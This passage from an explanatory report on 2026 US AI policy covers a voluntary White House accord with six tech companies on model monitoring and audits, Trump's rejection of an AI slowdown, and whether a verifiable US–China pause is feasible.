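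The White House accord places lighter demands on companies than any of these plans except perhaps resilience. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page document on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it commits the companies to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the controls, and accept outside audits. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that in December the companies promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and that they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter note that such promises can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

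Trump refuses to slow AI down. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blames "negative forces" for predicting things that he says won't happen. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". If the chance of catastrophe were close to zero, full speed would have the highest expected value in the table. His policy follows from that belief, but he has offered little evidence for it.

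He also sees AI as a contest with China, as Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. This argument is stronger because it would change the scores. If China built superintelligence at full speed during an American pause, the pause would prevent nothing and the United States would give up some of the benefits, so none of the four rules would favour a pause.

The argument fails if China would also stop. The statistician Will Fithian wants the United States to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate an international deal. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have agreed that safety measures are necessary, according to iDNES.cz. But Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that in September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international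 structures that could constrain innovation. A pause that both countries could trust would probably need such a structure, because each would have to check that the other had stopped.
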